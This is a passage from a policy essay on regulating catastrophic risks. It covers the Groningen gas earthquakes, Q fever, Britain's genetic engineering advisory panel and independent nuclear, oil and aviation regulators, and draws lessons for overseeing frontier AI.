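SodM did not normally do its own research, but KNMI and the research institute TNO had no staff to spare, so two SodM inspectors, Annemarie Muntendam-Bos and Hans de Waal, analysed the data themselves. It was only by chance that SodM employed people who could do this. Earlier studies had combined all the gas fields in the northern Netherlands and assumed a constant number of earthquakes per year. The inspectors looked at Groningen alone and dropped that assumption. Within weeks they concluded that the data gave no basis for setting a maximum earthquake strength,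 so an earthquake could bring down walls or even whole houses.

SodM told NAM on 13 September and the ministry later that month. An official wrote that at a smaller field the government would have stopped extraction immediately. Another memo, on 31 October, argued that the precautionary principle required an immediate cut and that "buying time" was out of the question. The director-general for energy, Mark Dierikx, first wanted to know whether KNMI, TNO and NAM agreed with SodM, and did not pass these warnings on to the outgoing minister, Maxime Verhagen.

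Dierikx also attended the partnership's management board and sat on GasTerra's supervisory board. On 3 November, Van de Leemput told senior Shell managers that "we can influence the brief" for the new minister at the next board meeting, because Dierikx would be there. Dierikx later denied having given the companies such influence. He believed that partners should speak openly and that anyone could offer an opinion in the hope that it would reach the minister.

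On 5 November, the day Henk Kamp became minister, GasTerra sent the ministry an estimate that 27 billion cubic metres a year from Groningen would be enough, compared with production of about 50 billion. The rest could come from other fields if the network operator added nitrogen to make that gas suitable for Dutch boilers. But the estimate assumed normal temperatures, and cutting production to that level would have required GasTerra to buy back about 10 billion cubic metres it had already sold and cost the state about €5 billion.

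Officials never gave Kamp this estimate. They doubted that the nitrogen plants were ready for heavy use, but did not ask the operator. Its project manager later testified that at least 85 percent of the capacity would have been available. Officials did warn Kamp that a cut might cause panic on the gas market, but the inquiry found no research to support this claim.

By January 2013, SodM, KNMI, NAM and Shell agreed that earthquakes could exceed the previously estimated maximum magnitude of 3.9 and that faster production made earthquakes more frequent. On 22 January, SodM advised the minister to cut production as fast and as far as was realistic. It estimated the chance of an earthquake of at least magnitude 3.9 in the next 12 months at about 7 percent, assuming that the true maximum was 5. It expected a 40 percent cut in production to result in 40 percent fewer earthquakes, which would have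 reduced that chance to about 4 percent.

NAM replied that a cut would only postpone the earthquakes. Shell's Pieter Dekker compared production to a film that can run faster or slower without changing what happens in it. SodM accepted that a cut might only delay the earthquakes, but thought the delay would give researchers time to find a safer way to extract the gas. NAM's argument also depended on the partners eventually emptying the field. They never did, so slower production would have spared residents some of the later earthquakes.

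On 25 January the cabinet approved Kamp's decision to commission more studies and leave production alone. He planned to reconsider once NAM submitted a new extraction plan in December.

### What happened in 2013

GasTerra treated its ten-year production limit as a sales target, and had even persuaded a power station in Limburg to switch to Groningen gas. On 13 December 2012, its supervisory board approved a plan to sell as much Groningen gas as possible in 2013, with forecast sales of 48.9 billion cubic metres. Several of the board's members were also discussing the earthquakes on the partnership's other board at the time. Both of the ministry's representatives voted for the plan, and neither raised the proposal from the ministry's own officials to cap sales at that forecast.

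After a cold spring, GasTerra told the ministry that production would be higher than expected but could still be reduced. In June, officials told it to carry on. Production for the year reached 54 billion cubic metres, twice what GasTerra had said would be enough. By the ministry's rule of thumb of €2 billion for every 10 billion cubic metres, the 5 billion cubic metres above the forecast earned the state about €1 billion. GasTerra's supervisory board rated the company's sales performance for the year 10 out of 10.

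Kamp told the inquiry that failing to cap production at the forecast was one of his three mistakes. He had not known that GasTerra was trying to sell more than planned. The Committee of Inquiry agreed that officials had kept him badly informed, but also blamed him for not asking harder questions.

### How extraction ended

Kamp proposed limiting gas extraction to 40 billion cubic metres in 2014. The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, wanted a higher limit because of the budget, and the cabinet settled on 42.5 billion. Budget compromises like this are ordinary politics, but this one also affected how much earthquake risk the cabinet accepted.

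Residents and local authorities had more success in court. In November 2015 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, set a lower limit on extraction than the minister had. In 2017 it overturned another of the minister's decisions because he had not properly weighed residents' safety. That year, interest groups also won a court order for prosecutors to investigate whether NAM was criminally liable. The Committee of Inquiry calls this order the real tipping point. Shell and ExxonMobil then asked the state to make extraction a legal duty, so that NAM would no longer be responsible for it.

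The residents used the legal standing that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted third parties to have, but they had to find their own evidence and had no place in the negotiations. Their route was also slow, with more than five years passing between the Huizinge earthquake and the 2018 decision to end extraction.

SodM's position improved over the same period. It had lacked the expertise to analyse a strong earthquake in 2006, and in 2014 it confused the ministry by recommending the closure of some wells without repeating its call for a general cut. Under Harry van der Meijden, who became its head that year, SodM avoided learning how much gas the country needed so that this would not influence its judgement of what was safe. The Mining Act has explicitly protected residents' safety since 2017. After another strong earthquake in January 2018, a new minister, Eric Wiebes, went further than SodM's latest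 advice and decided to end gas production altogether. He expected production to fall within four years to below 12 billion cubic metres, the level at which, according to SodM's research in January 2013, earthquakes might almost cease.

The supply problems ministers feared did not occur. Van der Meijden noticed that each cut SodM recommended proved feasible. The Committee of Inquiry concluded that the partners had used security of supply as a "smokescreen", since the ministry could have reduced the country's need for Groningen gas but did not seriously try before 2018.

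The parliamentary inquiry's main conclusion was that the partners had systematically ignored the interests of the people of Groningen, to whom the Netherlands now owed a "debt of honour". By early 2023 the field had caused almost 1,600 earthquakes and residents had filed more than 267,000 damage claims. More than 27,000 buildings needed checking or strengthening, and builders had finished about 30 percent of that work. Many people had waited years for a decision on their homes, and researchers found that those with repeated damage developed health problems that could shorten their lives.

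NAM, Shell and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, had apologised between 2015 and 2019, but the committee saw little improvement afterwards. Rutte testified that he only realised in 2018 how strange the 2013 production level was. The committee recommended a stronger regulator, simpler compensation and a guarantee of enough money for future claims. In April 2023 the cabinet announced a package of about €22 billion over 30 years. Extraction stopped that October, and a law closed the field permanently in April 2024. Earthquakes have continued, as SodM expected, because underground pressure differences remain. The committee did not expect the strengthening work to finish before 2028.

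### Did the search for agreement cause the failure?

Dierikx told the management board in January 2013 that the ministry saw no reason to cut production because the experts disagreed. This gave NAM something close to a veto over cuts. The ministry required agreement before it would reduce production, but not before it let production rise.

Requiring agreement can make a government much less likely to act on a real danger. Suppose four organisations examine such a danger, and each has an 80 percent chance of recognising it, independently of the others. The government will act 41 percent of the time if all four must agree, and 99.8 percent of the time if one warning is enough. But if each organisation also has a 10 percent chance of seeing a danger that isn't there, acting on a single warning will cause a false alarm 34 percent of the time, while requiring agreement will almost never cause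 one.

Waiting for agreement can be sensible when setting wages, where a needless intervention does about as much harm as a missed one. But many false alarms may be acceptable if they help prevent an irreversible disaster. A government could also let one warning trigger a temporary limit and require wider agreement to lift it. SodM in effect advised this, since it wanted production reduced while NAM did its research.

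Consensus is only part of the explanation, however. The experts had agreed on the most important facts, including the link between the speed of production and the number of earthquakes. They still disputed whether cutting production would reduce the total risk over the life of the field, and NAM's owners stood to lose money if it did. The officials also left out information that nobody disputed, such as the country's capacity to add nitrogen to other gas.

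The gasgebouw's consensus was also narrow. No member of the partnership lived with the consequences of its decisions, and members settled disputes at the dinners, before any meeting. In Norway, by contrast, unions disagreed with their regulator and employers in a standing forum, and sometimes in public.

### Did the state's share of the profits cause it?

Budget concerns came up at almost every stage. Officials listed the budget among their reasons against a cut in gas extraction in January 2013, the finance minister resisted a cut in 2014, and in 2016 the finance ministry put off a €500 million nitrogen plant that would have made later cuts easier. By the time the cabinet decided to end extraction, state gas revenue had fallen from €15.3 billion in 2013 to €3.2 billion in 2017 and the economy had recovered. Much of the fall in revenue came from cuts that the regulator and the courts had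 already forced, so it was partly a result of the change in policy as well as a cause.

A financial stake did not decide everyone's opinion. Jan Dirk Bokhoven headed EBN, which managed the state's share in the field, but when he saw SodM's draft in December 2012 he thought production would have to fall. He wrote that he did not want to have to explain deaths in 2014 by saying the partners had seen no need for a cut. Norway's government also earns a great deal from oil and owns most of Equinor, but it had placed offshore safety under its labour ministry, and workers could halt dangerous work themselves.

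In Olson's theory, an encompassing organisation weighs the total loss to society, regardless of who suffers it. The theory can therefore accommodate Groningen, even though a national government is about as encompassing as an organisation can be and almost all the damage was in the Netherlands. If gas earns a country €15 billion in a year and earthquakes cause €1 billion of damage, such an organisation has good reason to continue, and under the theory it need not compensate the people whose houses crack. Up to 2006, only about 1 percent of the national investment fund, which was partly financed by gas revenue, went to the northern Netherlands.

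### Q fever

A Dutch ministry made a similar mistake during an outbreak of Q fever, without billions in revenue at stake. People can catch this bacterial infection by breathing in dust from infected goats. Doctors reported 168 cases in 2007, 1,000 in 2008 and 2,354 in 2009, mostly in the south, where many people live close to large goat farms. The government made goat vaccination compulsory in the worst-affected area in 2009, but did not order the killing of pregnant goats on infected farms until that December. Reported cases fell to about 500 in 2010.

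*Van verwerping tot verheffing* (2010), the official evaluation by a committee under Gert van Dijk, found that the government acted too slowly while waiting for more certainty about the source. The agriculture ministry was responsible for both controlling livestock disease and the interests of livestock farming, much as the Ministry of Economic Affairs was responsible for both gas and safety. The health ministry had no such conflict, but it depended on the agriculture ministry for measures on farms.

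The government also delayed acting on the goat farms, although the state had no share in their profits, so removing the treasury's stake in Groningen gas would not have been enough to prevent delay. In both cases, a ministry that served the industry could wait for proof while people who had no part in the decision bore the risk. A government that asked its economics ministry both to attract AI developers and to judge whether their models were safe would create the same conflict of interest, even if it owned no shares in the developers.

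## How did Britain's panel of scientists, unions and employers govern genetic engineering?

From 1976 to 1984, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), a British panel of scientists, trade unionists, managers and members of the public, reviewed proposed experiments in genetic engineering. The field's own pioneers feared that it might create new diseases. GMAG is the nearest precedent for negotiating the control of frontier AI. It began work before anyone had been harmed, and it covered companies as well as universities. But it soon came under pressure to match looser American rules, and its union members could not prevent this.

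### What scientists feared

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. At Stanford, Paul Berg's team was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours. *Risk and regulatory culture* (Huzair, 2020) describes how the virologist Robert Pollack warned that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and is widely used in laboratories. Some people imagined bacteria that could spread cancer, while others worried about bacteria that resisted antibiotics or produced new toxins.

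Nobody had the data to estimate how likely any of this was. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to pause the most worrying experiments. *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell, 1984) reports that Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned those experiments in its own laboratories the same month.

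About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most experiments if researchers contained the organisms in two ways. Physical containment meant stricter laboratory barriers for experiments with a higher estimated danger. Biological containment meant using bacteria or viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists judged a few experiments too dangerous to attempt.

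The scientists at Asilomar also faced the threat of legislation, though people often remember the meeting as voluntary restraint. Lawyers there warned them that federal agencies would regulate them if they did not agree on a way to regulate themselves.

### Who sat on the panel

The British government was already worried about laboratory safety. In 1973 a technician had caught smallpox at a London laboratory, and two people visiting another patient on her hospital ward caught it and died. A working party under the bacteriologist Robert Williams consulted unions and employers about recombinant DNA and recommended a central panel to advise on experiments. The Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs (ASTMS), a union with members in laboratories, lobbied Williams for the panel and for union seats on it. The union was more used to going to court after accidents, and saw the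 panel as a chance to prevent them.

Russell counts 19 members on the panel: eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists, four representatives of the public interest, two managers and a chairman. The education ministry, which also promoted research, appointed them. It published no criteria for choosing the public's representatives. After two years it asked one of the more critical representatives to leave. He was the philosopher of science J. R. Ravetz, and he wanted to stay, while two of the others were keen to go. The Dutch cabinet also recommends the independent experts on the Social and Economic Council, so a similar panel on AI would need rules to stop ministers from removing critical members.

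GMAG worked alongside the Health and Safety Commission, which parliament had created in 1974 to oversee safety at work. The Commission's members came from the national union federation, the employers' confederation and local government, and its executive arm employed inspectors who could enforce the law.

In its first attempt to regulate genetic engineering, in 1976, the Commission proposed that anyone intending to alter the genes of any organism should have to notify its inspectors. Scientists pointed out that this would cover making yoghurt and having children. The Commission adopted a workable definition only after consulting GMAG. Unions and employers knew a great deal about safety law, but they needed scientists to tell them which work it should cover.

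Britain was not a strongly corporatist country. Unions and employers shared responsibility for safety at work, but unlike in the Netherlands, they had no permanent place in general policymaking. Their influence depended more on which party was in power.

### Reviewing experiments one by one

Researchers sent GMAG a description of each proposed experiment. The panel assigned it to one of four containment categories after considering the experiment, the laboratory's facilities and the staff's training. Williams had expected these decisions to form a kind of case law. By mid-February 1978 the panel had received 102 proposals from 27 centres, with 31 proposals falling into the two strictest categories. Safety inspectors had to visit a laboratory before it could start work in either of these categories.

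Notification was voluntary until August 1978, when it became a legal duty for both universities and companies. Even then, nobody had to follow GMAG's negotiated advice. But the advice carried legal weight, as Taylor explains in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*. Inspectors with statutory enforcement powers could use it as the standard for judging whether a laboratory had met its general duty to work safely.

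This took four years from the call for a pause. Research moved much faster than the regulatory decisions, according to *Manipulating Genetic Research*, Kingsbury's review of *The Politics of Uncertainty* (1986), a history of the panel by David Bennett, Peter Glasner and David Travis. The delay was tolerable partly because scientists had already paused the most worrying experiments. A panel on frontier AI would need a similar pause, or it might still be agreeing on definitions when developers released the models it was meant to review.

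In the United States, by contrast, scientists dominated the advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, and unions and employers had no seats. The NIH published detailed guidelines in which researchers could look up the containment their experiments needed. The guidelines bound only scientists with federal funding, though companies followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several of which would have covered industry, but none passed. Britain could extend its rules to companies more easily because it already had a general safety law.

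The American system was more open, however. The NIH committee met in public, while GMAG, which gave selected organisations a vote on its advice, met in private. Professor Robert Pritchard complained in 1979 that GMAG reached its decisions with "all the openness of a papal enclave".

### The argument over secrecy

Companies feared that describing their experiments to GMAG would reveal commercial secrets to rivals and might prevent them from getting patents. The union members accepted that some information should stay confidential, but refused to sign a secrecy agreement that might conflict with their duty to the workers they represented.

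In December 1977 GMAG adopted a compromise for commercially sensitive proposals. If the chairman agreed that a proposal was sensitive, only members with no conflicting interest who had signed a confidentiality declaration could see it. The union members abstained from the vote and had not signed the declaration by the following month, according to parliament's official record, Hansard (1978). A parliamentary subcommittee later objected that the panel now seemed to have "first and second class members".

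Russell defends the compromise because it affected few proposals and the union members were unlikely to judge the technical details. But it denied union members the full information that Ayres and Braithwaite thought a third party needed. In frontier AI, the most sensitive proposals would probably include the most dangerous ones. From July 1978, British law at least let members disclose the panel's business if somebody's health was at risk. A panel on AI could have a similar exception, which might make confidentiality easier for unions to accept.

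### The Birmingham smallpox case

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox. She died on 11 September, a year after the world's last known natural case. Her mother caught the disease from her but survived. The head of the laboratory, Henry Bedson, killed himself.

A separate government panel of experts with no union members, the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, had recommended that the laboratory be allowed to work with smallpox. Russell reports that the group's inspector noticed in 1976 that the laboratory lacked an airlock, a shower and changing facilities, but overlooked this because Bedson was an experienced virologist with a reputation for safety. The inspector spent most of the visit discussing smallpox research with him. This looks like cultural capture, which could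 also happen in frontier AI because specialists there tend to know one another too.

The government asked the microbiologist R. A. Shooter to investigate. Four of the six investigators belonged to the panel that had approved the laboratory, but they still criticised its inspection. Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, records that an observer from the national union federation took a full part in the investigation.

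The government received the report in December 1978 but withheld it from the public because safety inspectors were prosecuting the university. It sent advance copies to the university, the unions and a few others so that they could act on any urgent dangers, according to Hansard (1979). ASTMS then published its copy, but the government did not publish the report until July 1980.

The drawback of early publication was that it made accusations public before a court had heard them. The magistrates dismissed the case, the university rejected much of the report, and nobody established how the virus reached Parker. But people who worked with dangerous organisms learned about the failed inspection much sooner than they would have from the government.

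ASTMS did this without a seat on the pathogens panel. The case is therefore evidence that an independent union with access to information is valuable, and only indirectly that a vote is. A union member on the panel might have asked why the laboratory had no airlock, but might equally have deferred to Bedson as everyone else did. The government offered the unions one seat in December 1978 and later reformed the panel on the model of GMAG.

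### How the rules loosened

GMAG's original categories depended largely on how closely the inserted DNA was related to human DNA. In November 1978 the panel proposed a scheme by the biologist Sydney Brenner, based on how an escaped organism could hurt someone. Researchers had to estimate three probabilities: that the organism would get into a human body (access), that the inserted gene would work there and produce a protein (expression), and that the protein would cause harm (damage).

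Multiplying the three chances gives an overall risk. If a hypothetical experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of access, a 1 in 1,000 chance of expression and a 1 in 100 chance of damage, the overall risk is 1 in 100 million. Multiplying also compounds disagreements, so an expert who thinks each chance is ten times higher will get an overall risk 1,000 times higher.

In a trial of the method, people's estimates differed greatly, but they ranked the experiments in much the same order. Negotiators may therefore be able to agree on which experiments need the strictest precautions, even when they cannot agree on a probability. But a ranking does not show whether the riskiest experiment is safe enough to allow, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

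The scheme allowed looser containment for researchers who only wanted to copy a gene and did not need it to work. This helped companies less, because they usually wanted the gene to produce something they could sell. The employers' confederation opposed the scheme and asked for rules like the American ones, which the NIH had just relaxed. The unions wanted to keep GMAG's controls.

Huzair, drawing on the historian Susan Wright, describes how the panel then changed under a new chairman. The first chairman, Gordon Wolstenholme, had usually waited while the union members consulted their organisations. William Henderson, who replaced him in January 1979, promised scientists fewer delays and refused to give the union members time to consult. By March, the scheme's criteria were very close to the NIH's. The union members kept their four seats but lost the ability to delay decisions, which had been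 an important part of their influence.

International competition also created pressure to relax the rules. In 1979 a Swedish company threatened to move its work abroad if it did not get permission at home. American scientists had complained in 1978 that their rules put them behind Europe, and British industry complained soon afterwards that its rules put it behind America. Both could be partly right, because each country was stricter about different experiments. Suppose Britain is stricter about viruses and the United States about plants. If each relaxes its stricter rule to match the other's, both end up with weaker rules. Russell calls this a process of revision to the lowest common denominator.

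The Conservative government elected in 1979 favoured deregulation and saw biotechnology as a promising industry. It abolished GMAG in 1984. The minister said, in Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*, that experts increasingly thought the hazards "though real, are less than had been feared", and that large-scale industrial use needed different arrangements. The replacement committee reported to the Health and Safety Commission. It kept the employers, unions and experts but dropped the public-interest members, which made it closer to ordinary corporatism than GMAG.

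### Learning or commercial pressure?

Taylor, secretary to the replacement committee, attributes the loosening to experience. Scientists did learn in the meantime that animal and plant genes work differently from bacterial genes, which made them much less likely than people had feared to become active in bacteria by accident. In January 1978 experts from 27 countries met at Ascot to consider the original worry about viruses, and concluded that bacteria carrying viral DNA could not produce infectious viruses. Only five of the participants worked with recombinant DNA, so most had little to gain from a reassuring answer.

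In 1989, new regulations in Britain extended the law to the use of modified organisms and their release into the environment, and made local safety committees and risk assessments compulsory. They also required less paperwork for work the regulator considered low-risk.

*Molecular Politics* (Wright, 1994) explains the policy as the result of a struggle among companies, scientists, unions and other interests. On this view, the science was too uncertain to dictate particular rules, so political power determined how it was interpreted. Some of the reassuring evidence was weaker than it looked. A 1977 meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that random pieces of animal or plant DNA were very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic disease. The chairman's summary spread widely and helped justify looser rules. But the science-policy scholar Sheldon Krimsky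 later pointed out that the meeting had not settled whether this strain could pass its new genes to ordinary gut bacteria.

Supporters of looser rules also argued that years of experiments had revealed no hazards. Russell objects that only a small proportion of those experiments had tested for any.

The two explanations are compatible. New evidence gave regulators a good reason to relax many of the rules, and commercial pressure probably affected how fast they did it and how closely Britain followed the United States. The feared epidemic never came, which supports the scientists' reassessment but doesn't show that the panel would have resisted industry if the danger had been real. Companies would still have wanted rules no stricter than their competitors', and the unions would still have had only four votes.

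The unions also had a direct reason to worry about this danger, because an escaped organism would probably infect laboratory workers first. Huzair suggests that the unions' role helped keep the debate on workers' safety rather than wider risks to society. Mark Richmond, one of the panel's scientists, surprised members of parliament by telling them that the panel had agreed early on not to consider the social consequences of the research. A frontier AI panel that defined its task as narrowly could do that task well and still overlook most of the people at risk.

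## Do independent regulators do better against catastrophic risk?

An independent regulator can refuse a dangerous project without the agreement of those who would profit from it. The Dutch mining regulator could only advise the minister to cut gas production, and the British panel on genetic engineering could only advise laboratories. Regulators have held the power to refuse projects longest in nuclear power. Separating the regulator from the industry's promoters seems to help, but some regulators with strong formal independence have still put a company's finances ahead of safety.

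### The case for independence

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain may announce that it will never build dams there. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will build a dam rather than let the houses flood, so they build there anyway. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the government has good reason to announce it and, later, good reason to abandon it.

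Giandomenico Majone applied this idea to regulation in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996). Elected politicians hold power for a limited time, and a new majority can undo their promises. Majone concluded that they can make long-term promises believable by handing some decisions to bodies that voters cannot remove.

A minister who has promised to block unsafe AI models will face the same temptation. By the time a model fails its safety test, the developer has already spent billions on it and customers are waiting. Blocking it will bring complaints at once, while a disaster will probably not happen before the next election.

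The developer can foresee this. In a hypothetical case where adequate safety work would cost it €2 billion and a blocked model would cost it €10 billion, the work is worth paying for only if skipping it would raise the chance of a block by more than 20 percentage points. If the developer expects a minister to block an unsafe model 10 percent of the time and an independent regulator to do so 50 percent of the time, only the regulator gives it enough reason to do the work. A regulator known for firmness might therefore rarely have to block a model.

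In *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005), Fabrizio Gilardi measured how far governments had followed this logic across 17 countries and seven sectors. He scored each regulator's legal protections, such as fixed terms of office and control of its own budget. Electricity and telecoms regulators were generally more independent than those for food safety, medicines or the environment. Governments had therefore used independence more to reassure investors than to protect the public from physical harm.

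Gilardi also found that regulators were less independent in countries where many political actors could block a policy change, perhaps because policy there was already hard to reverse. Dutch coalitions and standing negotiations might provide some of the same stability, but they can preserve a dangerous policy as easily as a cautious one.

### Nuclear power in the United States

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and decide whether the stations were safe. By the early 1970s critics, including some of its own scientists, were accusing it of playing down doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

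The NRC has up to five commissioners, who serve five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party, and the law allowed a president to dismiss one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, four years after the NRC began work. President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. In 1977 a valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators had misread what was happening. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC made sure that operators at other plants learned from this, and those at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake. The NRC was formally independent, but it had inherited staff and habits from its predecessor.

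By 2001 that explanation was much weaker, yet the NRC made another serious mistake at Davis-Besse. Its staff suspected cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by 31 December. The owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown at the end of March, and the two sides settled on 16 February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the lid's thick steel, leaving only about a centimetre of lining to hold in the cooling water.

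The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had accepted the delay largely to save the owner money. Although the NRC was an independent regulator, it had compromised with the owner over a safety risk, much as unions and employers compromise over pay.

### Fukushima

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, turned the American separation into an international rule. Its members must keep the regulator's work effectively separate from that of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. They review one another's reports every three years, but the convention sets no penalties for violations.

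Japan had joined the convention, yet its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in 2007 and judged NISA effectively independent. They suggested only that the law could make this clearer.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and cut off the electricity that cooled its reactors, three of which melted down. The owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, almost three times the height it had planned for. It asked for further study instead of building defences, and gave the figure to the regulator, NISA, only four days before the disaster.

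In July 2012, the Japanese parliament's investigation commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the Fukushima accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. NISA, the nuclear regulator, and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut all power to the station, but NISA did not make the company act. NISA also failed to pass on precautions that the United States had introduced after the attacks of September 2001. The commission thought these precautions might have prevented the accident.

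The nuclear regulator responsible for Fukushima lacked formal independence, but it also lacked expertise and the will to confront the plant's operator. Kurokawa's commission warned that renaming institutions or replacing people would not be enough.

Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The authority is attached to the environment ministry, and the prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. The law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority made every plant meet stricter rules before restarting, and no Japanese reactor ran between September 2013 and August 2015. In November 2024 it rejected a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

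These decisions imposed large costs on companies before anyone was hurt, so they are better evidence of a change than the absence of another accident. The government has still bypassed the authority, though. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on reactors' working lives into a law that the industry ministry administers. One of the authority's five commissioners had voted against the plan.

France's record is a reason not to blame every accident on a regulator's lack of independence. Its nuclear regulator answered to ministers, including the industry minister, until a law made it independent in 2006. By then France had run more than 50 reactors for many years without an accident as bad as Three Mile Island. Disaster investigators also tend to find conflicts of interest without checking how many similar bodies had the same conflict and no disaster.

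### The Dutch exception to negotiation

In the Netherlands, the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ANVS) decides whether a reactor is safe, rather than unions and employers. The ANVS began work in 2015, combining nuclear staff from several parts of government, including the Ministry of Economic Affairs, and became a legally independent body in August 2017. The infrastructure ministry, which is not responsible for energy policy, now oversees it. Its minister appoints the board but can dismiss members only for unfitness, incompetence or other serious personal reasons.

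Dutch nuclear policy still involved negotiation. In 2006 the government and the owners of the Borssele plant agreed that it could stay open until the end of 2033 if it remained among the safest quarter of comparable reactors in the European Union, the United States and Canada. The parties bargained over how long the plant could run, but left its safety ranking to a committee of outside experts.

ANVS has never dealt with a severe accident, and the Netherlands has only one working nuclear power station, so the regulator's record is little evidence of how well it would prevent a rare disaster. Its existence does at least show that a corporatist country can exempt a dangerous technology from its usual way of making decisions.

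### Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX

The Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore drilling, had much the same conflict of interest as NISA. It leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from them while also overseeing their safety. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

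The rig's crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. The Minerals Management Service had no rule requiring the test or governing how to conduct it. President Obama's commission of inquiry found that the agency had too little money and expertise, and that the pursuit of revenue had weakened its attention to safety. The Interior Department's inspector general separately found that one inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it.

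The regulators here lacked formal independence. By 2011 the government had divided leasing, revenue collection and safety among three agencies, but all three remained in the Interior Department. The commission had wanted the head of the safety agency to have a fixed term and more protection from politics.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was more independent when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX. In 1996, Congress had removed its duty to promote aviation, and its head serves a five-year term, although the agency is part of the Department of Transportation. But American law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, and Boeing's employees did most of this work for the MAX.

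The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. A congressional inquiry later published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more would crash over the fleet's lifetime. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the planes keep flying while the company rewrote the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did.

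The FAA had the legal power to act and, after the first crash, an alarming estimate of the risk. It was formally separate from industry, but that was not enough because it had handed much of its judgement to the company. Foreign regulators provided a second safeguard. A released AI model is harder to contain than a plane, but if several regulators could stop sales in their own markets, one agency's mistake would still be less likely to decide the outcome.

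### Can a regulator know enough?

The FAA relied on Boeing's staff partly because they knew the aircraft better than the FAA's own engineers did. A frontier AI regulator would have the same gap in expertise, and nationality rules make it worse in Brussels. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office must hire European citizens, few of whom are technical AI experts.

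In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American policy researcher Dean Ball argues that governments are badly placed to oversee frontier AI. He points out that public agencies adopt new technology slowly, but that a regulator would probably need advanced AI to oversee advanced AI. He also cites the agency that enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties often supported the controls, but Congress did not give the agency enough money or modern computer systems.

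But Ball acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited capable experts. Two Dutch inspectors worked out the danger in Groningen when better-funded companies had not. A regulator needs enough people to choose the tests, repeat the important ones and recognise a bad answer, which is far fewer than a developer's whole workforce.

The NRC goes further by stationing inspectors permanently at nuclear plants and rotating them so that they do not become too loyal to one plant. Davis-Besse had such inspectors, but the corrosion there still went undetected for years. Being close to the company gives a regulator a chance to find a problem, but the regulator must also look in the right place and be willing to order an expensive shutdown.

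### The cost of too much caution

Officials may lose their careers for approving a dangerous product, but if they block a useful one, they seldom hear from the people it would have helped. A regulator protected from industry and elections might therefore become too cautious, and nobody could easily correct it.

President Trump made this complaint about the NRC in an executive order in May 2025. He noted that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, and he set an 18-month limit for decisions on new ones. The count is unfair to the NRC, because high construction costs, slower growth in electricity demand and cheap gas also discouraged new plants. But excessive caution can do harm. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated that higher electricity prices after Japan closed its reactors led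 to about 1,280 deaths in 21 cities by 2014, because people used less heating in cold weather.

In the earlier worked example, approving the model costs the world €33 billion on average if the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, but refusing it costs €12 billion if the chance is 1 in 10,000.

Delay is also usually easier to correct than a catastrophe. A regulator that wrongly refuses a model this year can approve it next year, although patients may have died waiting for a medicine the model would have helped discover. This is a good reason to accept some excess caution, but not an unlimited amount. That reason is weaker if a careless foreign developer would use the delay to get ahead.

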